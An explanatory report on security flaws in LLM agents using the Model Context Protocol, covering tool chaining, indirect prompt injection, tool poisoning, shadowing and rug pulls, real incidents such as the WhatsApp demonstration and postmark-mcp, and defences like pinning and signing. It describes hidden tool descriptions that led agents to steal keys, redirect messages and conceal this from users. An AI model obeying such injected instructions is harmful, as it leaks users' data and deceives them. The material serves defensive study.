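# Tool chaining attacks and tools that change after approval in LLM agents

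## How agents get their tools and what users approve

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a model that can also call tools, which are functions that do things like search the web, query a database, change a file or send a message. These tools create two security problems. An attacker can lead an agent through a series of calls that the user permits individually but whose combined effect no single tool would allow. A tool can also change after a user approves it, so that the approved version no longer exists. This is a history of both problems under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 to let AI applications find and call external tools.

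Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, trace the practice of connecting models to tools back to 2023, when OpenAI introduced function calling, a structured way for a model to call outside programs. Plugin stores followed, but each platform had its own format, so developers had to rebuild a tool for each one. MCP replaced these formats with a single message format. Developers adopted it quickly, and in July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

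### One request, step by step

The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains the model and connects it to servers, which are local or remote programs that offer tools. For each server, the host runs a client, a small connector that communicates only with that server. The design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) state that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and combines what arrives from all the servers. This stops one server from spying directly on another, but text from one server can still reach the model that operates the others, and many of the attacks rely on this.

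An agent might have three tools, each from a different server. One fetches web pages, one reads local files and one sends emails. The user asks the agent to look up a conference's registration deadline, check it against travel notes on the computer, and email the answer to a colleague.

The host's clients first send each server a `tools/list` request. The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake that used to come before this request, according to the list of changes in Model Context Protocol (2026). Each server returns its tool definitions. A definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally lists the tool's arguments. For the email tool, these would be a recipient, a subject and a body. A definition can also include a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as whether the tool only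 reads data.

The host then puts the definitions and the user's request into the model's context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. The model uses this context to pick a tool and fill in the arguments. It chooses mainly by the tool's description, which, as *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out, is free text that the protocol does not validate. The model also reads the smaller descriptions nested inside the input schema.

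The model cannot run tools itself. It outputs its choice, the client sends a `tools/call` request to the right server, and the server executes the tool and returns a result, often as plain text. The host adds the result to the context, which the model rereads before calling another tool or answering the user. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides this cycle into seven steps, from the first connection to the final answer. The sixth matters most here because the model has just received a result and may call more tools without further user input.

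In the example, the context after the first call contains the user's request, three tool definitions and the full text of a web page written by a stranger. After the second call, it also contains a private file. The email server receives a recipient, a subject and a body, and cannot determine where the body text came from.

### When the host asks the user

A user may get a say at installation, at a tool's first use, and before each call.

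Installing a local server means letting the host run a command that fetches and starts a program. Some hosts reduced this to one click, and an attacker could hide a harmful command behind the link. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a proposal that is now final, requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command without truncation, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for explicit approval before running anything. The rule covers only new installations, so servers already on the machine are unaffected. The user approves a command line, which tells most people very little about what the program will do later.

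A host may also ask the user for approval the first time the model tries to call a particular tool, and save the answer. The protocol doesn't mandate a specific way of interacting with the user, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), so the host's developer decides what a saved approval covers. It could apply to the tool's name, its definition at the time of approval, or everything the server offers from then on.

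The approval prompt before each call gives the user the most information, because the call's arguments don't exist until then. If the agent is sending an email, for example, the user can see the recipient and the contents. The specification recommends showing inputs to the user to prevent data leaks. With auto-approval, a host setting that lets tool calls run without asking the user each time, the user no longer sees the arguments before the call runs. The user's only decision is then the one made at installation or first use, before there was any web page, file or address to judge.

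Frequent approval prompts give people a reason to switch on auto-approval. Shen and colleagues list approval fatigue as a separate threat. In their example, a note-taking server requests permission to save a note fifty times a day until the user stops reading the prompts, then later requests permission to delete all the notes. They also describe dialogs that cut off long text, hiding the important part. These scenarios don't measure how often users approve requests without reading them, but they suggest that a prompt before every call protects users less in practice than in theory.

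### What the specification asks of hosts

The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts get a user's approval before calling a tool, but does not strictly require it. The overview of the November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but under the document's own conventions "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. The overview also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce such principles. The July 2026 page on tools states, in capitals, that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a call, and that applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. In standards of this kind, SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, so a host with auto-approval can still conform.

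The wording on metadata is firmer. Clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This makes sense because the author of a tool that deletes files can label it read-only. But the rule names only annotations, and the text that steers the model is mostly the description. The 2025 overview applies the warning more broadly, to "descriptions of tool behavior", but again without a capitalized requirement word such as MUST. The annotation rule also exempts trusted servers without giving a test for when a server should lose that trust.

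The specification provides for changes to tool lists. A server that can announce changes declares the `listChanged` capability. The client must then open a subscription and request notices about tools, because a server must not send types of notice that the client did not request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The notice does not describe what changed, so the client has to send `tools/list` again to get the new definitions. The published diagram of the exchange ends there, with no step for showing the changed tool to the user. Sending the notice is also only recommended (a SHOULD), and a hostile operator has good reason to skip it.

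A client may cache a tool list for a period that the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). This period is only a hint, and Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows the server to change its tools before it ends. The host can then show the user one definition while the server already uses another.

### Four things that can change after a yes

The tool definition is the easiest to check for changes because the server has to send it, so a host that kept the old copy could compare it with the new one. A changed description matters even if the program behind it stays the same, because the model reads the description. An operator can hide instructions to the model in a tool definition, which is called tool poisoning.

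A tool's code can change while its definition stays identical. For example, an email tool could keep the same name, description and schema but gain a line of code that copies every message to a third party. The change would not appear in the `tools/list` response.

A tool's results can change even when its definition and code do not. The web fetcher is meant to return whatever the page currently contains. No user can approve results in advance, and a host that raised an alarm at every new result would be useless. A tool's operator can also choose to return different text on different days.

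Control of a server or its address can also pass to someone else after users approve it. Shen and colleagues describe a trusted server whose domain registration expires. An attacker buys the domain, and every client that used the old service now connects to the attacker's. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account gets much the same result without changing the address.

A dynamic trust violation is any change after approval that means the approval no longer describes the tool in use. Even a routine update by an honest developer can be one. A rug pull is a deliberate violation, in which a tool behaves well until the user has approved it and then becomes malicious. Shen and colleagues found no mechanism in the protocol for checking that a tool's definition or implementation is still what the user authorised. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) attributes this to the lack of mandatory signing or version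 pinning, so a server may pass an audit and later behave differently.

How exposed a user is depends a lot on where the server runs. A local server is a program on the user's own machine, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that it runs with the same privileges as the client. The user can inspect its files, which stay the same until someone replaces them, unless the start command fetches the latest version at each launch. Shen and colleagues therefore advise fixing the version. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes a remote server as "a web API". It has no automatic access to the user's disk, but its operator can replace the code at any time without any visible change on the user's computer. Many local servers also call remote services, so their output can change even when the version is fixed.

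### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results reach the model as text in one context, and the protocol enforces no boundary between instructions and data. Shen and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the hostile text is in the user's input, from indirect injection, where it is in a document, web page or database record that a tool retrieves.

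The indirect form requires very little when an agent has all three tools. Suppose the conference page contains instructions for AI assistants to read a certain local file and email its contents to an outside address, presented as part of a routine check. The user never sees these instructions, but the model reads them and already has the tools to carry them out if it complies. Zhao and colleagues use the same set-up of web search, file access and email in their motivating example, and call it a common configuration. Their attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any server, or tamper with the traffic between them, but can plant text where a tool will find it and owns a mailbox. When the host runs calls automatically, the user gets the search results as usual and notices nothing.

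An agent in this position is a confused deputy, an older security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. The agent is allowed to read the user's files and send the user's mail. The author of the web page is not, but can get the agent to do both by writing instructions on the page. Ordinary access control does not catch this because the file server receives a valid request from the client the user connected to it. The email server cannot detect the attack either, because the architecture deliberately withholds the rest of the conversation from it.

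MCP's official security guidance uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly. There, the deputy is a proxy server that connects MCP clients to an outside service and logs in to that service under one fixed identity for all of them. When a user first consents, the service's login page leaves a cookie in the browser. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the login page skips the consent screen because the cookie is present, and the authorisation code goes to the attacker. The model plays no part in this version, but it is another case where a user's earlier consent is applied to something they never saw.

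### Two entries in one taxonomy

The MCP-38 taxonomy, which Shen, Toyoda and Leung published in March 2026, divides threats to MCP systems into 38 categories and includes only those that someone has demonstrated in a laboratory or in production. It groups threats by the kind of countermeasure they call for, so behaviour change after approval (MCP-16) falls under identity, trust and supply chain, while tool chaining (MCP-17) falls under prompt injection. The remedy for behaviour change is mostly cryptographic, such as signing tool definitions so that a client can detect a substitution. Tool chaining calls for isolation inside the host, to keep what one tool returns from steering another.

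It seems right to treat tool chaining attacks and tools that change after approval as separate problems. Signing each of the three tools would not stop the attack from the hostile conference page, since no tool has changed. Isolating the tools from one another would not reveal that the email server has a new owner who keeps a copy of everything the user meant to send.

A tool that changes after approval can also start a chain through other tools. Suppose the operator of the web fetcher turns hostile a month after approval and begins adding instructions to the pages it returns. The fetcher still cannot open files or send email, but the injected instructions can lead the model to do both, using a file reader and an email tool that are exactly what the user approved. Shen and colleagues describe a similar attack in which a weather server's definition tells the model to add a hidden recipient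 to every email. The weather server never calls the email tool, and the log shows only a legitimate message.

A change can also supply a missing link in the chain. An agent that can fetch pages and read files but can't send anything out is fairly safe from this kind of theft, though a fetch request can itself carry data in the address. An update that gives one of the agent's servers a tool for posting messages completes the chain, and the user may have approved every server long before. None of the three consent questions is about the session as a whole. Yet users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk belongs to the session and not to any single server, according to a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

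## Approved tools that turned hostile in 2025

In April 2025, within five months of MCP's release, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* described how a server could hijack an agent using only the text of its tool definitions. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, named this attack "tool poisoning". It works because the model reads a tool's full description, while the user typically sees a simplified version.

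In a test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a free-text note, which addition doesn't need. The tool's description instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer, put their contents in the note, and hide this from the user by explaining how addition works. The files held the user's MCP settings, which often include credentials for other servers, and a private key for logging in to remote computers. Cursor's agent read both files and sent their contents. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed little more than the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out the stolen key.

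A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a tool from a different server, which Invariant Labs called shadowing. In a second test, Cursor had a trusted email server and a hostile server with another adding tool. According to the adding tool's description, all emails had to go to one address for technical reasons. The agent then sent the user's emails to that address, even when the user had named another recipient, without needing to call the adding tool. The agent never mentioned the switch in its replies, so the only trace was in the arguments of the email calls.

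The disclosure also covered rug pulls in which a tool's description changes after approval. Invariant Labs compared these to attacks on the Python Package Index, a public store of software packages, where attackers had uploaded packages and later added harmful code to them. Rug pulls are especially hard to notice when the operator combines them with shadowing, because the hostile server looks fine when the user inspects it and the log later contains only calls to trusted tools.

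Both tests used only one editor, Cursor, and servers built for the purpose. They show that the attacks worked in this setup in spring 2025, but not how reliably, because Invariant Labs gave no success rates.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing in one attack. It went as follows:

1. The user's agent is connected to a trusted server that can list WhatsApp chats and send messages. The user adds a second server, which belongs to the attacker and offers one tool that returns a random fact of the day.
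2. At installation, the description of the fact tool is a single harmless line, and the user approves it.
3. The second time the attacker's server starts, it sends a different description under the same tool name. The host does not ask for a new approval.
4. The new description has nothing to do with facts. It tells the model that WhatsApp messages have to go to a certain phone number, and that the message must include the user's chat data. It presents both as technical requirements.
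5. The user asks the agent to send someone a message. The model calls the trusted WhatsApp tool, but fills in the attacker's number and adds the chat data to the text.
6. Cursor asks the user to confirm the message. The dialog shows an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". The stolen data is in the same field, but so far to the right that the user would have to scroll to see it, and Cursor hides the scrollbar.
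7. The user confirms, and WhatsApp delivers the data to the attacker.

In this scenario, the user loses the data even with auto-approval switched off. The user sees a prompt at installation and another before the message is sent, but none when the tool's description changes. Invariant Labs found that some hosts showed the description at first but did not notify users of later changes. Sandboxing the attacker's server would not have helped, because the attack needs only the description. WhatsApp's encryption does not stop the attack either, because the agent sends an ordinary message from the user's account.

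Invariant Labs wrote that the attack could take the user's entire chat history "when in context". The attacker uses the hostile description to obtain the result of an earlier request to list chats, and so gets only what the agent has already loaded. The operator can choose when and whom to attack. A server could send the hostile description for only an hour, or to a few selected users, and leave very little for an investigator to find.

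Two days after publishing the demonstration, Invariant Labs added a version that needs no hostile server. The attacker sends the victim a prepared WhatsApp message, which the model reads when the agent lists the chats. This version leaked the user's contacts, but it was somewhat harder to get working. The researchers had to imitate the format of the tool's results, and they suspected that models give less weight to instructions in a result than to those in a tool definition. If that's right, an attacker has a reason to get a tool approved first. Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on the attacks that week, thought both versions worked because models trust any sufficiently convincing text.

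### Four conditions for a rug pull

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, a proposal for signed and versioned tool definitions, set out four conditions that make a rug pull possible:

- The operator can change the code on a server without notifying the client or the user, particularly if the tool keeps its name.
- Clients typically do not fetch and check the complete definition again before each call.
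- If the name and version number stay the same, nothing triggers a new request for approval.
- Users already trust the tool, and are unlikely to examine something they believe they have vetted.

Their example is a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later the provider, or someone who has broken into the server, adds code that searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files. The version number stays at 1.0, so the client does not ask the user for approval again. A client that compared tool definitions would have caught the WhatsApp attack but not this one, because only the wallpaper tool's code changed.

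Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the conditions with an invented tool. Two cases from 2025 involve software in real use, and the tool definition did not change in either case.

### MCPoison: a changed configuration

In Cursor, a project folder can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's machine, and the arguments for that command. Teams often share project folders through a Git repository, where members download each other's changes. When Cursor first found an entry, it asked the user to approve it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval only to the entry's name, a flaw they called MCPoison.

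An attacker could add a harmless entry to a shared project, such as a command that prints a line of text, and wait for a colleague to approve it. The attacker could then replace the command but keep the entry's name. When the colleague next downloaded the changes or reopened the project, Cursor ran the new command without requiring approval again. In the researchers' demonstration, the command opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine, and did so again every time the victim returned to the project.

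The user had approved a particular command, but Cursor treated this as approval of anything under the same name. Bhatt and colleagues describe the same missing re-approval, but here it concerns a file on the user's own machine. The attack does not depend on any text that the model reads, although the title of the vulnerability's public record, GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), could suggest a changed tool definition. The replacement command does not have to start an MCP server.

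Anyone who read the incoming changes to the repository would have seen the new command, though people don't always check configuration files closely. Cursor could have detected the change by storing the approved command and comparing it with the current one.

*CVE-2025-54136*, the flaw's entry in MITRE's standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. The attacker needed write access to a repository branch that the victim was using, or another way to write files on the victim's machine. This limits the attack mostly to colleagues, outside contributors with write access, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts. Tenable, another security company, states that nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

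Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry in the configuration file, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. This check still doesn't cover the program that the entry's command starts, which can change while the entry stays the same.

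### postmark-mcp: one changed line of code

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. It had put the code for its own MCP server on GitHub, but says it had not published the server on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. In September 2025 someone else published a copy of the code there under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first fifteen versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 then added one line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an address belonging to the package's developer.

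The user had approved a tool for sending email, and the tool definition gave no sign of the change. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of version 1.0.18. The model fills in a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional fields, none of which is for blind copies. The server adds a blind-copy address itself after the call arrives. A user who read every approval prompt would therefore have seen the right recipient and text. The confirmation returned to the model also names only that recipient. The code reports its version to the host as 1.0.0, much like the unchanged number in the wallpaper example.

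In the code that Snyk published, the package's second tool, which sends emails from a template, does not contain the line that copies emails. Koi's claim that the server copied every email is therefore not quite true of that code.

Comparing the code in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have revealed the change, and so would checking the user's email logs, which list the extra recipient. A fingerprint of the tool definition would not have revealed it. Koi found the change because its scanning software flagged the new version for a change in behaviour.

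The number of victims is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed about 20% were in active use, and counted each of those as an organisation that sends 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day, which Koi presented as guesses. The Hacker News (2025) put the package's total downloads at 1,643. A download may come from an automated scan or a repeat installation, so the real number of users could be much lower. None of these reports names a victim or counts emails that were actually stolen.

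The case is also a weaker example of earned trust than the early reports suggested. The package was clean for only about two days, since Snyk dates the first version to 15 September 2025 and The Hacker News dates the malicious one to 17 September. Koi had warned of tools that are "completely legitimate for months" before they turn. Only people who installed the package in those two days and then updated it experienced a real rug pull. Anyone who first installed the latest version after the malicious release got the hostile code from the start, so nothing changed after approval. These later users trusted the package mainly because it looked like Postmark's own. Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of impersonation tool poisoning, a term Invariant Labs uses for hidden instructions.

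The developer did not answer when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. It was gone by 25 September, according to Snyk. Copies already installed kept forwarding emails, and there was no fixed version to update to, so each user had to find and remove the package. Postmark also advised users to check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, now lists version 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

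### More packages that changed

Five days after its first report, Koi described a hostile update to mcp-runcommand-server, a package that lets an agent run commands on the user's computer. This case fits the idea of a rug pull better. The package appeared on npm on 6 September 2025 with no malicious code, and its developer waited until 30 September, when it had hundreds of installs, to release the hostile version. The update added two reverse shells to the same outside server, one that opens during installation and another that opens when the MCP server runs. The command tool still worked normally. Installing the new version, even just to inspect it, compromised the user before any host could ask about a tool call.

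In both cases the attacker published the package. In November 2025, by contrast, a worm called Sha1-Hulud spread through npm and infected the MCP server published under the npm account name of Postman, a company that makes API testing software and is unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 as malicious but does not give a number of victims. The worm stole credentials and posted them on GitHub, copied itself into other packages that the victim could publish, and in some cases could delete the user's home directory. Checking that a package really came from the company it claimed to represent would have protected users from postmark-mcp, but not from the infected Postman server.

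Staying on an older version would have protected existing users in all three cases, but only from changes to the package itself. Most packages rely on other packages, called dependencies, and those can change too. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on tests by the security company Corelight in which MCP servers with a fixed version still silently pulled in new dependencies. The settings file of postmark-mcp, which Snyk also published, shows how this can happen. It lists five dependencies and accepts newer releases of all of them, so two people could install the same version of the server a month apart and run different code.

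### An attack through the definition alone

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft carried out by changing only the tool definition, the method used in the WhatsApp demonstration. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, describes the closest case, a campaign from August 2026. The campaign targeted real projects but has no known victims.

The server in this campaign, productivity-suite, offers one tool that formats text and another that summarises it. It counts each client's tool calls and, after the third, adds instructions to its tool definitions for the model to search the user's machine for login keys and cloud credentials and to hide this from the user. The server's code does not change, because it contains both versions of the definitions from the start. A reviewer who connects to the server, reads the definitions and tries a tool once or twice would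 see only the harmless version.

The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files. On 10 August 2026, a single account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen would have added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had closed 19 without merging them and left four open.

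Pillar Security triggered the switch on the live server with three harmless requests. Its published example shows the hostile text in the server's prompt templates, which MCP servers can offer alongside tools, and the public source code makes the same switch in the tool definitions. This is good evidence that the server worked as designed, but there is no evidence that an agent ever obeyed the instructions and handed over a key.

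There may be victims even though none are known. A changed package leaves its code on the user's disk, where an investigator can find it, but a remote server can switch back to its harmless definition after an attack. If the host did not keep the old versions, the user has nothing to compare.

Fogel recommends that hosts store a fingerprint of each definition when the user approves it and ask for approval again if it changes. A host that checked only when it first connected would miss the change in a server like this one, which always presents the approved text at connection and the hostile version a few calls later, when the host next refreshes its list. The server also declares the `listChanged` capability, so it could prompt a client to fetch the hostile text sooner.

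## Pinning and signing tool definitions

The WhatsApp demonstration succeeded because nothing compared the second description with the one the user had approved. With pinning, a program stores a fingerprint of each tool definition when the user approves it, and refuses or flags any later definition that differs.

### How a pin works

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from a longer text. SHA-256, the usual hash function for this, always gives the same 64 characters for the same input, and nobody has found two different inputs that produce the same output. Changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash.

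Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a draft security layer for MCP, describes a detailed version of the procedure. The general method goes as follows:

1. The client puts the definition into a standard form. Otherwise two programs could list the same fields in a different order, or write the same number as 1 and 1.0, and produce different hashes for one definition. Sharif uses RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and allows only one way of writing each number.
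2. The client computes the hash of the result.
3. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the hash with the server's address and the tool's name.
4. Each time the server sends its tool list, the client repeats the first two steps and compares the new hash with the stored one.
5. If they match, the tool stays available. If they differ, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again.

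An email tool might have a one-sentence description and a schema with fields for recipient, subject and body. If the operator adds an instruction to the description a month after approval, directing the model to include a second address, the hash no longer matches and the client can withhold the tool before the model reads the change. But if the operator leaves the definition alone and adds server code that copies each message elsewhere, as in postmark-mcp, the hash still matches.

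The client has to compute the hash itself. In Sharif's draft, the server sends a hash along with the signed definition, and the client compares it with the stored one. The listed steps don't include recomputing the hash. If a client followed them literally, a hostile server could sign a new description, send the old hash with it and pass the comparison.

A pin also protects only the fields included in the hash. The draft's summary describes signatures over the full tool object, but the hashed object contains only the name, description, input schema and author's address. It leaves out the title, annotations and output schema. *MCP Tool Drift*, a short worked example in code, has the same gap, which Spinov acknowledges. An operator could therefore change the label on a file-deleting tool to read-only without changing the hash, which matters if a host uses that label to decide when to ask the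 user for approval.

Many pinning tools rely on trust on first use: the client accepts whatever it sees first and guards only against later changes. Sharif's procedure simply stores a hash for any tool that lacks one. A server could exploit this by leaving its approved tools unchanged and adding a new one whose description steers how the model uses the others. To prevent this, a client has to treat every new tool as a change that needs approval.

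### Scanners and wrappers

Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, a scanner with pinning, within days of its WhatsApp demonstration. *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a command that finds the MCP servers in a user's configuration files, retrieves their tool descriptions, checks them for hidden instructions and uses hashes to detect changes since the last scan.

In this mode, MCP-Scan checks servers only when someone runs the command. A server can change its definitions an hour after a clean scan and change them back before the next. A scanner that lists tools without calling them would also miss the hostile text that the productivity-suite server adds after a client's third tool call. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires that a server's set of tools not vary as a side effect of other requests on the connection. This arguably prohibits such a switch, but a hostile operator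 can ignore the rule.

A wrapper avoids the timing problem by checking every message between the host and the server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* introduced one called mcp-context-protector in July 2025. At installation, it blocks the whole server, so not even the tool descriptions reach the host. The user reads and approves the definitions in a separate command-line program, and the wrapper stores the approved configuration.

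If the server later adds a tool or changes a tool's description or parameters, the wrapper blocks that tool until the user approves it. The wrapper also checks the server's general instructions to the model, which hashes of individual tools don't cover, and blocks the entire server if they change. During the review, it makes terminal control characters visible because an attacker can use them to hide text from the user.

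This design would have stopped the WhatsApp attack when the fact tool's description changed, provided the user rejected the new text. It works with any host and server without changes to either. But the wrapper has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether a call fits what the user asked for.

### ETDI

A pin shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in June 2025, adds digital signatures. A tool's provider signs the definition with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact text.

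Under ETDI, the provider signs the complete definition, including the input and output schemas, a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client might get the provider's public key with the host application, from a trusted key registry, or through a certificate system. The client must verify the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning, or refuse to call it.

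The permissions are part of what the user approves. For the wallpaper tool, they would be internet access and the right to change the desktop background. A definition should also state what the user needs to use the tool, such as a paid subscription.

Any change to the definition requires a new version number and a new signature. When a client meets a new or updated tool, it follows a procedure that Bhatt and colleagues give in simplified code:

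- It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if this fails.
- If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
- If the version number is higher than the approved one, it asks again.
- If the version number is the same but the content has a different hash, it logs tampering and asks again.
- If the version number is lower, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.
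- It then stores the version, the hash and the permissions as the new approval.

The fourth step is weaker than ETDI's own principle that a version never changes, because the user can still approve the altered content. The fifth leaves a bigger gap because the code, as written, continues after the warning and stores the older version as approved without asking anyone. An attacker could use this to bring back a properly signed old definition that the provider had withdrawn because of a flaw. A real client would need to forbid such rollbacks.

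### Beyond the definition

Bhatt and colleagues also try to cover changes in the service behind a tool. Many tools pass requests to a web service, and an OpenAPI file can describe that service's operations, inputs and outputs. An ETDI definition can include a hash of this file. If the provider adds an operation to the service, the hash changes even if the tool's description stays the same, and the user has to approve a new version.

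A hash computed by the provider makes an honest provider's changes easier to see. It does much less against a hostile provider, because nothing in the client's procedure checks the hash against the running service. Even a correct hash covers only the interface, so a service can accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output while keeping a copy of the data.

A variant of ETDI uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another. An identity provider issues a signed token for a specific version of a tool with specific permissions, and the client accepts tokens only from providers it trusts. Many clients can rely on the same provider, which can withdraw a token if the tool is found to be compromised. However, OAuth permissions are enforced only where a service checks the token, so they would not by themselves stop a local wallpaper program from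 reading the user's documents.

The last layer is a policy engine, a separate program that permits or denies each call. It receives the tool's identity, the action, the target and the circumstances, such as the user, the time and earlier actions. For example, it could let a tool read one folder during working hours and refuse everything else. Bhatt and colleagues also propose that it track which tool called which, so that it can block forbidden sequences and limit the length of any sequence. In MCP the model chooses each call, and one tool doesn't normally call another, so a developer would first have to decide what counts as the caller.

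Bhatt and colleagues built a modified version of MCP's Python development kit to show that their design is feasible. They did not measure how many attacks it stops, how much delay it adds, or how users respond to the prompts. Their conclusion that ETDI "effectively mitigates" rug pulls therefore rests on argument alone. They acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys, that remote policy checks slow calls down, and that the benefit depends on broad adoption. Trail of Bits also raises the adoption problem, since server and host developers would both have to change how they work. Its own wrapper requires no changes from either group.

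### Five ways past a pin or a signature

Trust on first use fails if the server is hostile from the start, because the client stores the hash of a poisoned definition and then checks only that the definition hasn't changed. Signatures don't help either, because a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned definition, as Sharif acknowledges. They do make it harder to impersonate a known provider, but only if the client knows which key to expect. Users of postmark-mcp had no official npm package to compare it with.

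Someone who steals a provider's private key can sign definitions as that provider. Pinning still detects a changed definition, because its hash will not match the stored one, but the user then sees a prompt about a new version from a familiar provider and has little reason to refuse it. The usual remedy is revocation, in which an authority announces that clients should no longer trust a credential, but somebody must first notice the theft. Under Sharif's draft, clients refresh a list of revoked credentials every five minutes by default, but the check is compulsory only at the highest of its five trust levels.

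A provider can also turn hostile and sign a harmful change with its own key. ETDI then works as designed but does not protect the user. The signature is valid, the version number is higher, and the client asks the user to approve a definition that the provider has every reason to make look harmless. Signing does provide evidence of who was responsible, which may deter a company with a reputation more than an anonymous developer on npm.

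If the provider changes only the code, the client may not prompt the user at all. A client could pin a local server's whole package as well as the tool definition, but Shen and colleagues describe how a server can get around this by loading its main code from an outside address each time it runs, so that the installed package never changes. Users of a remote server have no package to hash.

Signed code can still be unsafe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads text from scanned documents and whose code and dependencies were validly signed. To do its advertised job, the tool sent documents to an outside service that the policy allowed. A hidden routine also kept data from earlier calls, such as a salary sheet, and added it to the next permitted request. The data leaked in all three trials with a signature check and a pinned publisher key. It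 also leaked under all seven configurations of MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that restricts which files and destinations a tool can reach.

Aun and colleagues' own defence limits the data a tool receives instead of judging its code. It starts a fresh copy of the tool for each group of destinations that may see the same data, gives the copy only that data, and discards the copy after the call. They detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, compared with disclosure in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the alternatives. The method assumes that somebody has labelled the data correctly and that the user controls the machine running the tool, so it does not suit a server run by a stranger. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either. That server was allowed to pass the email to Postmark's service and added a request for an extra copy, and Aun and colleagues exclude harmful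 commands to a permitted destination from the attacks they try to stop.

The fifth problem is that users may approve every prompt, which weakens any design that asks for approval again. Correcting a spelling mistake changes a tool's hash, just as adding a hidden instruction does, so a server that changes often produces many harmless alerts. Trail of Bits warns that users may start to miss signs of an attack or stop using such controls. For these servers, it advises organisations to have security engineers review the changes centrally. At the two highest trust levels in Sharif's draft, a client should reject a changed tool by default rather than leave the decision to the user.

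Some developers want fewer interruptions when a definition changes. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) sorts changes by how much they disrupt an agent's work. For a breaking change, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. For new features, it mentions the update at a convenient pause, and for the mildest changes, it updates itself without telling the user. This is a reasonable way to keep software running, but disruption is a poor guide to danger, because a hostile description can leave every old call working.

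### Checking each request against a contract

*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) checks each request before it goes to the tool, whereas most pinning tools check a definition when it arrives. For each tool, an operator writes a contract that specifies the permitted versions, the required permissions, the input schema, a size limit, and whether the tool reads, writes or destroys data. The contract also contains the SHA-256 hash of an approved OpenAPI file.

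For each request, ToolContractGate runs ten checks, such as whether the tool's name matches the contract and whether the arguments fit the schema. It then returns one of four decisions: allow, warn, hold for human review, or block. If the email tool's schema ruled out extra fields, the gate could reject a request that included an undeclared blind-copy field. It would miss a blind copy that the server's code added after receiving the request.

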